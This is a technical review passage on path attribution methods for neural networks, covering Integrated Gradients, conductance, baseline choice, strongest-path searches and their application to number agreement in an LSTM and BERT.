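A distribution concentrated at a single point gives the ordinary derivative, while a Gaussian gives SmoothGrad, which averages derivatives over noisy copies of the input. The noise has no effect in this example because the influences are linear in $x$. It can change the result for a network with kinks, but a narrow Gaussian around a saturated input still gives a derivative near zero.

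With the uniform distribution on the line, multiplying the average derivative by the change in the input gives Integrated Gradients, here $7 \times 2 = 14$. Lu and colleagues call the average derivative influence and the product attribution. The attributions add up to the change in the quantity of interest, although their completeness equation has the symbol for influence on the left. For vectors, the earlier expression $g^\top J_K \cdots J_1 d$ already includes the multiplication if $d$ is the full difference between input and baseline. Its average along the line is then a path contribution.

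An average over a dataset or a class of images is a typical sensitivity, not a share of any particular output, but it can still be useful. Leino and colleagues measured the influence of an image classifier's internal units, averaged over the images of one class, and kept only the units with the strongest positive and negative influence. For chainsaws, this raised the share of images that the network recognized from 14% to 71%, with no false alarms. They chose the number of units that gave the best result, which inflates the 71% figure, but choosing units by activation in the same way reached only 21%.

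### Multiplying before averaging

In the formula for path influence, the product is inside the average. Averaging each edge derivative first and multiplying afterwards would be cheaper, because one number per edge would serve for all paths. But it gives a different answer. Take

$$u = x^2, \qquad y = u^2,$$

with $x$ going from 0 to 1, so that $y$ also goes from 0 to 1. The edge derivatives are $2x$ and $2u = 2x^2$. Their product is $4x^3$, whose average is 1, the correct contribution of the only path. Separately, they average 1 and ⅔, and the product of these averages is ⅔.

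The missing ⅓ is the covariance of the two derivatives. Both are small near the baseline and large near the input, so the average of their product exceeds the product of their averages. If one rose while the other fell, the error would have the opposite sign. The order of averaging and multiplying doesn't matter in the running example, because each path has at most one edge whose derivative varies. It does matter in the longer network, where $y$ feeds into a second copy of the same operations. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the final output $z$ goes from 0 to 434. The derivative from $x$ to $y$ averages 7 and the derivative from $y$ to $z$ averages about 25.7, so multiplying these averages by the change of 2 in $x$ gives about 359.

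*LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) composes separately integrated scores. Within a layer of BERT, it applies Integrated Gradients once from the words to the attention heads and once from the heads to the layer's output. It scales each set of scores to add up to one, multiplies them along each route and adds the products over the heads. The composed scores also add up to one, but they only approximate the scores from integrating across the whole layer at once. How closely the two sets agreed depended mainly on the baseline for the attention step. Because the scaling guarantees the total, the total doesn't measure the error in the individual scores, which have to be compared directly with the whole-layer scores.

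### The contribution of a single neuron

Adding up the contributions of all paths through a neuron $h$ gives its conductance, which Dhamdhere and colleagues define as

$$\text{Cond}(h) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{dF}{dh}\,\frac{dh}{dx_i}\,d\alpha.$$

A neuron's conductance is the earlier node score, averaged along the line and multiplied by the change in the input. The conductances of a layer's neurons add up to the change in the output, provided no path bypasses the layer.

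Shrikumar and colleagues simplified the formula. As $\alpha$ increases, each input changes at the constant rate $x_i - x'_i$. By the chain rule, multiplying these rates by $dh/dx_i$ and adding over the inputs gives the rate at which $h$ itself changes. Therefore

$$\text{Cond}(h) = \int_0^1 \frac{dF}{dh}\,\frac{dh}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha \approx \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{dF}{dh}\bigg|_{k}\,(h_k - h_{k-1}),$$

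where $h_k$ is the neuron's value at the $k$-th of $m$ steps along the line. At each step, we multiply the output's derivative by the amount the neuron has just changed. The original version needed several extra gradient operators and scaled badly, whereas this one needs only an ordinary backward pass at each step. The price is that it no longer tells us which inputs the contribution came from. Dhamdhere and colleagues keep the longer formula for that purpose.

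The factor $dh/d\alpha$ also distinguishes conductance from the internal influence of Leino and colleagues, which averages $dF/dh$ alone. Suppose a network has one neuron, $h = -x$, and outputs its value. When $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output falls by 1. The neuron's conductance is −1, but its internal influence is +1. Dhamdhere and colleagues count this against internal influence. Their objection is fair if we want a share of the change, but +1 correctly measures how the output would respond to a rise in $h$.

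The inputs move along a straight line, but the neurons generally do not. Dhamdhere and colleagues prove that treating the hidden layer as a new input and drawing a straight line between its values can contradict the scores of the real inputs. In one case of their construction, two neurons compute $h_1 = x_1^2$ and $h_2 = x_2$, and the output is $\sqrt{h_1}\,h_2$, which equals $x_1 x_2$ for positive inputs. When both inputs go from 0 to 1, each has a score of ½, and so does each neuron under conductance. A straight line between the hidden values gives $h_1$ a score of ⅓ and $h_2$ a score of ⅔, but $h_1$ depends only on $x_1$ and should have the same score as $x_1$. Both methods produce a total of 1.

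Measuring a subnetwork's influence takes one backward pass at each step of the line, whether the subnetwork is a single path or contains millions. In that pass, Liu and colleagues set every neuron and edge outside the subnetwork to zero. They leave the forward pass unchanged, so the edge derivatives are still those of the intact network.

### Choosing a baseline

Completeness holds for every baseline, so it doesn't determine which one to use. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one whose output is near zero, which lets us read the scores as shares of the output and ignore the baseline. But different baselines can meet this condition and give different shares. In the running example, $y$ is zero at both $x = 0$ and $x = -1.5$. The path contributions add up to 14 from either baseline, but they are 8, 4 and 2 starting from 0, and 8.75, 1.75 and 3.5 starting from −1.5.

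Sundararajan and colleagues therefore also ask that the baseline contain no signal. Their counterexample is an image of a microscope with tiny, carefully chosen changes that bring its score for "elephant" to zero. If this image were the baseline, the attribution scores would partly reflect the microscope. For text, they suggest setting the word embeddings to zero, on the grounds that training tends to make the embeddings of unimportant words short.

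Liu and colleagues tested how much the baseline matters in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. They followed the 16,384 paths from one neuron to the score for the digit 3, and compared a black baseline with grey, white and the average image. The lists of strongest paths mostly overlapped by more than 80%, and on most images nearly all paths kept their signs. On the few images where nearly all the signs flipped, the neuron's activation lay between its values at the two baselines, so it rose from one baseline to the image and fell from the other. The test covers only one neuron, and all four baselines are meant to represent an empty image. A baseline chosen to answer a different question can change the ranking much more.

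Lu and colleagues use a baseline of that sort, a number-neutral noun. In "the boys behind the tree", only the embedding of "boys" changes along the line, so the contributions of its paths add up to the change due to the plural, and every path from "tree" contributes zero. To score "tree", Lu and colleagues neutralize that noun instead. The totals from the two lines need not add up to the effect of neutralizing both nouns. For example, if the output were $x_1 x_2$ with both inputs at 1, setting either input to zero would lower the output by 1, for a total of 2, but setting both to zero would lower it by only 1.

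### Sampling steps and the check on the sum

A program approximates the integral by evaluating the derivatives at $m$ points. Sundararajan and colleagues space them evenly and include the actual input but not the baseline. In the running example, this gives a total of

$$14 + \frac{8}{m}.$$

With $m = 1$, the only point is the input itself, so the result is the derivative times the input, which is 22. Four steps give 16 and a hundred give 14.08. Evaluating the derivative at the midpoint of each step would give exactly 14 even with one step, but only because the derivative in this example is linear.

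Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the right value, but they used up to 1,000 for a translation network. Language models often need step counts at the upper end of this range. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried settings from 100 to 1,500 and chose 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral and 1,000 for Qwen. *XU-RS* (2026) compares a prompt with 128 baselines, using 512 points for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five, for a total of 73,216 gradient evaluations.

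The standard check is to add up the scores and compare the sum with the actual change in the output. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap between the two equals the error in the numerical integral of the total derivative. If the gap is too large, the numerical integration needs more steps.

A small gap does not guarantee that each path's contribution is accurate, because errors can cancel. Suppose that $u$ and $v$ both equal $x^2$ and that $y = u - v + x$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the true contributions through $u$, through $v$ and directly from $x$ are 4, −4 and 2. Approximating them with four steps gives 5, −5 and 2. The sum is still exactly 2, although the first two contributions are each off by a quarter.

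This happened in the digit network. With 8 steps, Liu and colleagues got a sum within 1% of the change in the output. But on 179 of the 1,012 images, all 16,384 paths through the neuron had contributions of exactly zero, because none of the 8 points fell where the neuron was active. With 16 steps, this still happened on 38 images. At 64 steps, the strongest paths agreed with those at 512 steps by more than 90% on the vast majority of images. A vision transformer needed more steps. For pictures of pill bottles, the gap was 1.8% at 128 steps and 0.2% at 512.

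The individual scores are therefore worth checking as well. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains weather models, computes the scores with $m$ steps and again with $2m$, and measures the correlation between the two sets. The check on the sum complements this one, because correlation would not reveal that all scores are too large by the same factor.

Some estimators make the sum exact by design. *IG-Lens* (2026), which divides a language model's output among its layers, credits each step with the change in output observed across it, so the total is right even with one step. Such an estimator may also use derivatives to divide each step's change among several inputs or paths. That division still depends on the number of steps, but the sum is exact for any number, so it cannot be used to check whether there are enough.

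## Searching among too many paths

The formula for a path's contribution applies to a path the analyst has already chosen. Most networks have far too many paths to score one by one, so the analyst has to find the strong ones or score paths in groups.

We can count the paths in the two-layer LSTM that Lu and colleagues studied. In one layer at one time step, an influence can take four routes from the layer's input to its hidden state. Three go through the forget gate, the input gate or the candidate and then the cell state, and the fourth goes through the output gate. If the verb directly follows the subject, there are $4 \times 4 = 16$ paths. With more words, the influence can also stay in a layer from one time step to the next. Let $C_t$ and $H_t$ be the numbers of paths from the subject to a layer's cell state and hidden state at time $t$, and let $I_t$ be the number that arrive from below.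 Then

$$C_t = C_{t-1} + 3\,(I_t + H_{t-1}), \qquad H_t = C_t + I_t + H_{t-1}.$$

| Words between subject and verb | Paths |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16 |
| 1 | 152 |
| 2 | 1,089 |
| 3 | 6,946 |
| 4 | 41,561 |
| 5 | 238,806 |

These numbers match those Lu and colleagues report. "The boys behind the tree" has three words after the subject and therefore 6,946 paths, and their longest sentences have 41,561. They computed every path, which is exact but soon becomes impractical because each additional word multiplies the number of paths by about five or six.

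Splitting each vector into its 650 entries would multiply the number of paths by up to 650 at many of the edges. Lu and colleagues therefore ranked the paths between whole vectors first, then split only the part of the strongest path that runs along the second layer's cell state. The operations there act on each entry separately, so this part splits into 650 paths however long the sentence is.

In BERT, attention connects every word to every other word in each layer. In a six-layer model reading a ten-word sentence, a path can start at any of the ten words and pass through any of ten positions after each of the first five layers before it ends at the blanked-out verb. There are therefore $10^6$ paths. Distinguishing the eight attention heads in each layer multiplies this number by $8^6$, to about $2.6 \times 10^{11}$, even without the skip connections. Lu and colleagues report at least $10^6$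 and $10^{11}$ paths for their two graphs of BERT.

### Patterns and the greedy search

For BERT, Lu and colleagues replaced single paths with patterns. A pattern is a sequence of nodes that represents every path passing through those nodes in that order, whatever route the path takes between them. A pattern's influence is the sum of the influences of its paths.

Lu and colleagues prove that we can compute this sum without listing the paths. For a pattern $\pi = (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_k)$ and a distribution $D$ of inputs,

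$$\text{influence}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\prod_{i=2}^{k} \frac{d\pi_i}{d\pi_{i-1}}(x)\right].$$

The factors are total derivatives, so each includes all the routes between two neighbouring nodes of the pattern. The proof uses the argument for a single node's score at every node of the pattern. In the longer example network, the pattern $(x, z)$ covers all nine paths and has an influence of 649. Adding $a$ leaves three paths and an influence of 354. Adding $c$ after $a$ leaves one path, with an influence of 180.

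The greedy search, which Lu and colleagues call guided pattern refinement, starts with the pattern that covers every path and adds one node per layer. For a word $s$ and a quantity of interest $t$, it runs as follows.

```
pattern = [s, t]
for each layer except the last:
    try inserting each word's vector in this layer before t
    keep the one that gives the pattern the most influence
insert the blank's vector in the last layer before t
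for each pair of neighbouring vectors in the pattern:
    try inserting each attention head, and the skip connection if there is one
    keep the one that gives the pattern the most influence
```

If the word's total influence is negative, the search selects the most negative pattern instead. The result is a single path through the detailed graph. With ten words, six layers and eight heads, the search compares about a hundred patterns. It took around half a minute per sentence on one graphics card, with 50 points on the integration line.

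The search can miss the strongest path because it ranks each node by the summed influence of the paths through it. Suppose the paths through one node have influences of 5 and 4, and those through another node in the same layer have influences of 100 and −100. The sums are 9 and 0, so the search selects the first node and returns the path with influence 5.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their greedy search may not find the most influential pattern, so they test its results statistically. For 100 words, they compared the pattern it found with 1,000 random ones. On one of the agreement tasks, the greedy pattern was more influential than an average of 999.96 of the random patterns in the coarse graph and all 1,000 in the detailed one. This shows that the search finds unusually strong patterns, but it is weak evidence that they are the strongest, because 1,000 random samples would almost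 certainly miss a better path if only a few existed among $10^{11}$.

The number of patterns in the earlier greedy search on BERT grows only with the number of layers times the number of words and heads, and Lu and colleagues call the search polynomial. Du and colleagues write that it runs in exponential time, which is true of the full enumeration for the LSTM but not of the greedy search. Later in the same paper, they describe the greedy search more accurately as an approximation that might not find the correct paths.

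### Backpropagation with a maximum

For a single input, Du and colleagues find the strongest path exactly with one backward pass. Backpropagation can merge paths because multiplication distributes over addition. It works equally well with any other two operations $\oplus$ and $\otimes$ for which

$$a \otimes (b \oplus c) = (a \otimes b) \oplus (a \otimes c),$$

provided that they also satisfy a few simpler conditions, such as that the order of merging doesn't matter. A set of values with two such operations is a semiring. *Revisiting the Entropy Semiring for Neural Speech Recognition* (2023) uses the same framework for another purpose, at the same cost of one multiplication per edge.

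To find the strongest path, we keep multiplication and replace addition with the maximum. In the longer example network, the three paths from $y$ to $z$ have influences of 30, 28 and 1. Ordinary backpropagation stores their sum, 59, at $y$, while the new version stores their maximum, 30. At $x$ it compares $6 \times 30$, $4 \times 30$ and $1 \times 30$ and keeps the largest, 180. If each node also records which edge gave the maximum, we can follow these records from $x$ to recover the path $x \to a \to y \to c \to z$.

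This fails when an edge derivative is negative, because multiplying by a negative number reverses the order. Suppose two paths lead from a node to the output, with influences of 5 and −8, and the edge into the node has derivative −1. The highest influence of any complete path is 8, but a program that stored only the maximum, 5, would return −5. In their appendix, Du and colleagues solve this by storing both the most positive and the most negative value at each node, with a pointer for each. Multiplying by a negative derivative turns the most negative value into the most positive, and vice versa. If the sign of a path's influence doesn't matter, taking the absolute value of every edge derivative also works.

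The entropy version measures how evenly the influence is spread over the paths. If path $p$ has influence $g_p$ and $Z = \sum_p |g_p|$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_p \frac{|g_p|}{Z}\log\frac{|g_p|}{Z}.$$

It is 0 when one path has all the influence, and $\log n$ when $n$ paths have equal shares. For the three paths with influences 6, 4 and 1, it is 0.92, compared with a maximum of 1.10. To compute it without listing the paths, Du and colleagues give an edge with derivative $w$ the pair $(|w|, -|w|\log|w|)$ and use the operations

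$$(a, b) \oplus (c, d) = (a + c,\; b + d), \qquad (a, b) \otimes (c, d) = (ac,\; ad + bc).$$

The second rule works because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. The pass ends with $Z$ and $S = -\sum_p |g_p|\log|g_p|$, and the entropy is $\log Z + S/Z$. $Z$ is the sum of the influences' absolute values, so it can differ from the conserved total, which keeps their signs. For paths with influences of 600, −590 and 1, the conserved total is 11 and $Z$ is 1,191.

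### Tests of the strongest path and the entropy

Du and colleagues first tried the maximum on a task for which they could predict the answer. A transformer with one layer and two heads read ten numbers and had to decide whether the first one occurred again. The natural solution is to compare the first number's query with the keys of the others, so they expected the strongest paths to go through that query and those keys, especially the key for the repeated number. The trained model solved the task perfectly and matched all of these predictions. This supports the method, although the test compared its results with the researchers' idea of how the model should work, not with the effects of intervening on the model.

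They then used a six-layer BERT on 670 sentences with a subject and at least one attractor. For subjects, the strongest path followed the skip connections in most of the early layers and went through attention in the last, where 76% of the gradient they measured passed through the keys. Averaged over all words, the gradient went mostly through the skip connections in every layer, and the rest was more evenly divided between keys and values. Attractors showed a similar pattern to subjects, but with smaller gradients. Du and colleagues suggest that the model has to compare the subject with the attractors, because a word's key affects how much the blank attends to it.

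However, the 76% applies to paths between single numbers. Each such path carries only a tiny part of the influence between two vectors, and the many weaker paths through the values could together outweigh those through the keys. The path strengths are also derivatives at the actual input, so they can miss an influence that has saturated.

The entropy was less informative. It rose with the length of the sentence and the size of the network, as expected when there are more paths. Contrary to Du and colleagues' prediction, it did not consistently rise with the difficulty of the task, which they measured by training a two-layer transformer on growing amounts of data and adding up the losses. Among tasks with two possible answers, entropy seemed to fall as difficulty rose, and in a family of counting tasks it first fell and then rose. In BERT, among sentences of similar length, entropy had almost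 no correlation with the number of attractors.

Computing all the versions for one sentence took up to several minutes. The standard frameworks don't let users replace addition, so Du and colleagues had to write their own library.

### Why averaging prevents the shortcut

Lu and colleagues average each path's influence along the integration line, so the backward pass with a maximum no longer works. At a single input, the best way to continue from a node doesn't depend on how the path reached it (apart from the sign), so the program can discard all other continuations. This is no longer true for an average. Suppose we average over two inputs, and two routes, P and Q, lead to a node from which two continuations, A and B, lead to the output.

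| | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation A | 10 | 0 |
| Continuation B | 0 | 8 |
| Route P | 0 | 1 |
| Route Q | 1 | 0 |

A has an average influence of 5, and B has an average of 4. But P followed by A has no influence at either input, while P followed by B has an average of 4. A program that kept only A at the node would miss the best path through P.

Vector nodes cause the same difficulty at a single input. The value of a path between vectors is a sum over paths between their entries, so the best continuation depends on which entries the earlier part of the path has reached. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2023) met this problem in *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, which deals with networks whose data are graphs, such as molecules. Their scores follow a different local rule from the derivative but are also products along a path.

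### Finding the top $k$ paths

The strongest path may be only slightly stronger than the next hundred. For paths between single numbers, Xiong and colleagues find any number of top paths exactly. They first find the strongest path by absolute value, then group the remaining paths by where they first depart from it. One group starts at a different node, another shares the first node but not the second, and so on. The strongest path in each group is a candidate, and the strongest candidate is the second-strongest path overall. They then split its group in the same way, and the strongest remaining candidate is the third. To obtain $k$ positive paths, they continue the search past the negative ones. With their recommended kind of scoring rule, more than half of the top paths were positive, so the search usually had to find fewer than $2k$ paths.

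For paths between vectors, their algorithm is approximate. When it chooses the next node, it averages over the vector's entries, as if all of them continued in the same way. In their four datasets, the entries were similar, with an average cosine similarity above 0.8, and the approximate lists were close to the true ones wherever they could check by full enumeration. The approximation has no theoretical guarantee. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Mishne and colleagues, 2025) reinterprets it using the chain rule's sum over paths, and describes a simple algorithm that does the computation exactly and did better in the paper's experiments.

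Xiong and colleagues simulated an epidemic among 1,000 people and trained a four-layer network to predict who would be infected. The search found the strongest path in 0.14 seconds, while enumerating every path would have taken more than $10^{11}$ seconds, or over 3,000 years. The simulation also provided the true chains of infection, and the top five paths recovered 94% of them.

Averaged scores need a different algorithm. Lu and colleagues had concluded that averaging rules out a polynomial-time search. Liu and colleagues accept that their search has no polynomial-time guarantee in the worst case, but it is exact and efficient in practice. They arrange the paths as a tree whose nodes are beginnings of paths and whose leaves are complete paths. For each beginning, they compute an upper bound on the absolute contribution of all its completions. The search keeps a queue ordered by these bounds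 and always extends the beginning with the highest one. When a complete path reaches the front of the queue, its exact absolute contribution is at least as large as every remaining bound, so no undiscovered path can be stronger. The first $k$ complete paths to reach the front are therefore the top $k$.

One valid bound uses the best continuation at each input separately, which gives 10 and 8 in the table above. Route P has a bound of $(0 \times 10 + 1 \times 8)/2 = 4$, and Q has a bound of 5. Here both bounds equal the true best values. When a single route's best continuation differs between inputs, the bound is too high, and the search must examine more paths before stopping.

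An analyst merging the top paths into one graph must avoid counting shared parts twice. The algorithm in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) keeps a list of the path beginnings it has already counted and skips them when they recur.

### Selecting neurons instead of paths

Another way to reduce the number of paths is to keep only some of the neurons. One approach is pruning, which looks for the smallest set of neurons that gives the same output when all others are set to zero. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh et al., 2021) shows that such a set can have little to do with the original computation. In a ReLU network, many neurons are "dead" for a given image, meaning they output zero. Removing other neurons can switch them on, and the pruned network may then rely on them.

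To demonstrate this, Khakzar and colleagues wrote a pruning algorithm that never removes a neuron while it is dead. They applied it to an image classifier, VGG-16, on 1,000 images and kept 10% of the neurons. About 69% of these had been dead in the original network. Even with an existing pruning method, about 8% of the kept neurons had been dead. Matching the output is therefore not enough to show that the selected neurons originally produced it.

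Khakzar and colleagues propose selecting neurons by their contributions in the intact network. They score each neuron by either its value times its derivative or an integral from zero to its value. Both give a dead neuron a score of zero, so it can't be selected. With the integral, the scores in each layer add up to the change in the output when that whole layer goes to zero. Once the analyst keeps only the top 10%, the scores left in a layer no longer have to add up to any particular total.

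Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024) also select neurons in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, but they use them to explain the output with part of the sum over paths. For a given input, a ReLU network's output is a sum of linear terms, one for each path whose neurons are all active, plus bias terms. They work backwards from the output and keep a limited number of neurons per layer, choosing those that favour the predicted class. They use the linear model given by the paths through these neurons as the explanation.

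They illustrate the method with a small network:

$$y = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) - \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 4) + 2\big) - 1.$$

At $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 4$, all three ReLUs are active and $y = 3$.

| | Influence of $x_1$ | Influence of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Path through the first ReLU | −1 | 1 |
| Path through the second ReLU | −1 | −1 |
| Total | −2 | 0 |

Lim and colleagues keep only the path through the first ReLU, because the other path counts against the positive class and would make the explanation inconsistent. This makes $x_2$ appear to support the prediction. In the whole network, however, the two paths cancel, so a small change in $x_2$ has no effect at this input. The selected path shows one reason for the prediction but is misleading about the effect of changing $x_2$.

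In an experiment with VGG-16, Lim and colleagues inserted pixels into an image in order of importance and measured how quickly the class score rose. Their method scored 0.936, ahead of six others, the best of which scored 0.928. When they deleted pixels instead, where lower is better, it scored 0.179, behind two methods that scored 0.176 and 0.168. A method does well on insertion if it finds pixels that support the class, which is also the aim of selecting paths. Insertion doesn't test whether the analyst was right to leave out the opposing paths.

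### The effect of a threshold on the total

Conservation applies to the full set of paths. If we keep only the strongest paths, the sum of their influences differs from the total by the sum of the influences we dropped. In the longer example network, the nine influences are 180, 168, 120, 112, 30, 28, 6, 4 and 1. A threshold of 50 keeps the first four, which add up to 580, or 89% of the total of 649.

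When influences have mixed signs, the sum over the kept paths can exceed the total, and keeping more paths can move that sum further from the total. For influences of 600, −590 and 1, the strongest path alone has about 55 times the total of 11. For influences of 10, 6 and −6, the strongest path alone matches the total of 10, and adding the second raises the sum to 16.

A low threshold doesn't ensure a small error either, because a great many paths may fall below it. With 3.5 billion paths, influences of one millionth each could add up to 3,500. In BERT, the patterns that the greedy search found for the grammatical tasks carried only around 30% of the influence in the coarse graph and less in the detailed one.

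It is better to report the remainder as a separate item than to rescale the kept scores until they add up to the total, which would hide the loss. The remainder is the total from ordinary backpropagation minus the sum of the kept scores. In the example, the list would be 180, 168, 120, 112 and "all other paths: 69", which adds up to 649. The remainder can contain large contributions that cancel, so a small remainder doesn't prove that the omitted paths are weak. But if the top-$k$ search is exact, none of them can be stronger than the last path on the list.

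## What path attribution found in an LSTM and in BERT

A two-layer LSTM reading a short sentence has few enough paths to score them all. Lu and colleagues did this to find out whether the network makes verbs agree with their subjects by a general rule or by a collection of statistical patterns. They used the same model and sentences as *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019), which had searched for neurons that store grammatical number, so we can compare the two sets of results directly.

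The model had learned to predict the next word of Wikipedia articles, without any special training in agreement. It has two layers of 650 units and a vocabulary of 50,000 words. The sentences come from templates, which Lakretz and colleagues filled at random from short lists of words, making 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns. Lu and colleagues report results for three templates:

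- "the boy greets the guy"
- "the boy near the car greets the guy"
- "the boy near the car kindly greets the guy"

The network reads everything up to the verb, and the baseline is the same text with a number-neutral subject. The graph has a node for each gate, candidate, cell state and hidden state at each layer and word.

### The primary path

In every condition, the path with the largest average contribution had the same shape. At the subject, it enters the first layer's candidate and continues through that layer's cell state and hidden state to the second layer's candidate. It then stays in the second layer's cell state until the verb is due and leaves through the hidden state. Lu and colleagues call this the primary path. It never passes through a gate, and they describe it as the simplest way for the network to store a "number bit".

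To measure its importance, they divided its contribution by the sum of all positive path contributions from the subject.

| Words between subject and verb | Paths | Share, singular subject | Share, plural subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| "near the car" | 6,946 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| "near the car kindly" | 41,561 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

A share of 0.03 is large for one path among 41,561, more than a thousand times an equal share, but the other paths together account for the remaining 97% of the positive contributions. The shares therefore do not support Lu and colleagues' conclusion that the overall contribution of the other paths is insignificant compared with the primary path.

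The shares may also understate the primary path's importance, because the denominator leaves out the negative contributions. If the positive contributions add up to 100 and the negative ones to −90, a path contributing 3 has 3% of the positive total but 30% of the net effect. Lu and colleagues do not report the primary path's share of the net effect, so we can't tell how much of the conserved total it accounts for.

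They also computed how often the primary path contributes more than a randomly chosen path in a randomly chosen sentence. For singular subjects, it practically always did. For plural subjects, it did between 91% and 93% of the time. With 6,946 paths, 91% means that around 600 paths contribute more than the primary path in an average sentence. The primary path therefore leads on average, but other paths must be stronger in some sentences with plural subjects.

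### The noun in between

Lu and colleagues then neutralized the number of the intervening noun instead of the subject's. The strongest path from this noun had the same shape as the one from the subject but contributed less. When the two nouns differed in number, it usually pushed towards the wrong verb. In sentences with subjects like "the boys near the car", the intervening noun's total contribution favoured the right verb only 6% of the time. When both nouns were plural, this rose to 95%.

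The primary path's share of the subject's positive contributions was the same, to two decimals, whether or not the other noun was an attractor. Lu and colleagues therefore attribute the network's errors to a second contribution of the opposite sign, which sometimes outweighs the subject's. They count this as evidence for general knowledge, because the network handles the subject the same way in each context.

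The evidence is less clear than that, because the intervening noun also affects the verb in this network, whether or not it has the right number. English grammar gives it no such effect. Its influence takes the same route as the subject's, so the route doesn't distinguish a subject from any other noun, and something else must make the subject's contribution larger. Lu and colleagues suggest that the network uses prepositions such as "behind" to identify the head noun of the phrase, but they don't test this.

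### Two neurons

The part of the primary path that runs along the second layer's cell state splits into 650 paths, one for each neuron. Neurons 125 and 337 stood out in every condition. Each contributed more than a randomly chosen neuron at least 97% of the time.

Lakretz and colleagues had found the same two neurons by a different method. They set each of the network's 1,300 units to zero in turn and measured the accuracy on every template. They number the units across both layers and call these two 776 and 988. Without unit 776, accuracy on sentences like "the boys near the car" fell from 92% to 48%. Without unit 988, accuracy on sentences like "the boy near the cars" fell from 87% to 54%. No other unit's removal consistently reduced accuracy on the harder sentences to around chance. This agreement is good evidence that the network depends on the neurons identified from path contributions,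 since setting a unit to zero doesn't involve derivatives.

Lakretz and colleagues call neuron 776 the plural unit and neuron 988 the singular unit, because removing 776 harmed only sentences with plural subjects and removing 988 harmed only those with singular subjects. Lu and colleagues, however, found both neurons influential for both singular and plural subjects. They suggest that zero, the value ablation gives a neuron, may not be neutral for grammatical number, in which case ablation could push the network towards one answer.

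Their measure may also hide a difference between the two neurons, because it only ranks each neuron against the others. For subjects, both neurons rank so close to the top that one could contribute much more than the other without any change in rank. For intervening nouns, the ranks are further from the limit and mostly fit the account of Lakretz and colleagues. In seven of the eight conditions with such a noun, the neuron that matches the noun's number has the more extreme rank.

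The other dispute is about short distances. Lakretz and colleagues found that removing either unit did little harm when the verb directly followed the subject or was separated from it by only one or two adverbs. They identified ten other units in the second layer that encode the number of the most recent noun. Removing all ten reduced accuracy on these sentences significantly more than removing ten random units. Lu and colleagues write that neurons 125 and 337 are the only important ones for short distances too.

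This conclusion goes beyond their analysis. They split only the primary path into neurons, and in the shortest sentences that path accounts for between a third and a half of the positive contributions. The rest could pass through the ten short-range units. Redundancy can also explain why both neurons contribute heavily in short sentences even though the network still works without either one.

### The compression test

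Lu and colleagues also tested the primary path by intervening on the network. They let the candidates of both layers respond to the sentence only at the subject, at the intervening noun, or at both, and set all the gates and all other candidates to their average values. In the reverse test, they set only the chosen candidates to their averages and left the rest of the network alone.

The table gives the accuracies for sentences like "the boy near the car". The first letter shows whether the subject is singular (S) or plural (P), and the second shows the same for the noun between the subject and the verb.

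| Network | SS | SP | PS | PP | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | .95 | .74 | .80 | .97 | .87 |
| Only the subject's path kept | .71 | .75 | .69 | .68 | .70 |
| Only the subject's path removed | .77 | .36 | .24 | .66 | .51 |
| Only the intervening noun's path removed | .95 | .94 | .92 | .91 | .93 |
| Both removed | .66 | .64 | .34 | .39 | .51 |

Keeping only the two candidates at the subject leaves a single open path, because every other route leads into a gate or candidate with a constant value. This path gives an accuracy of .70, where guessing would give .50, so it preserves 20 of the intact network's 37 points above chance. That is much more than its share of 0.05 to 0.10 would suggest. Accuracy depends only on which verb form has the higher score, so a small effect can be enough if it is consistent.

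With the subject's path removed, the network follows the other noun. It is right in 77% and 66% of the sentences in which that noun is helpful, but in only 36% and 24% of those in which it is an attractor. The mean over these conditions is .51, which looks like guessing, and Lu and colleagues describe it that way.

After Lu and colleagues set the two nodes to their averages, the subject's number had almost no effect on the network's choice of verb. When the intervening noun was singular, the network picked the singular verb for 77% of singular subjects and 76% of plural ones. When that noun was plural, the figures were 36% and 34%. In the intact network, the subject's number changes these percentages by more than 70 points, so information about it must pass almost entirely through those two nodes.

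However, this does not mean that it all takes the primary path, because setting the two candidates to constants blocks every path through either of them. Without these nodes, 4,794 of the 6,946 paths counted earlier remain, so the primary path is only one of 2,152 that the intervention blocks. This helps to reconcile the small share with the complete loss of agreement. Much of the remaining positive contribution may take paths that start like the primary path and branch off later.

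Removing the intervening noun's path raises accuracy from .74 to .94 and from .80 to .92 in the sentences with attractors. This is the best evidence that attractors cause errors through a contribution of their own. Removing the path slightly lowers accuracy when both nouns are plural, where the second noun had been helping. The intact network's mean accuracy on these four conditions is 87% here but 94% in Lakretz and colleagues' study, and this discrepancy remains unexplained. The two studies are closer for the template with the adverb. Lu and colleagues found the same pattern there, with accuracies of .96 for the intact network, .69 with only the subject's path, .55 without the subject's path and .99 without the intervening noun's path.

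### The gates along the path

The average values that Lu and colleagues used also contain information about the sentence's structure. All the sentences in a set share that structure, so the average forget gate at "near" has a value suited to a word between subject and verb. The test shows that the path can carry the subject's number when the gates have values suited to the structure, but not how the network sets those values.

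Lakretz and colleagues found part of the answer in unit 1150, which is in the second layer. Its activity stays high from the subject to the verb, even when a relative clause with its own verb comes between them, and then drops immediately. Its connections push the forget gates of both number neurons towards one and their input gates towards zero, so the neurons keep the grammatical number they already store and new nouns don't overwrite it. These connections are exceptionally strong, between 7 and 16 standard deviations from the average.

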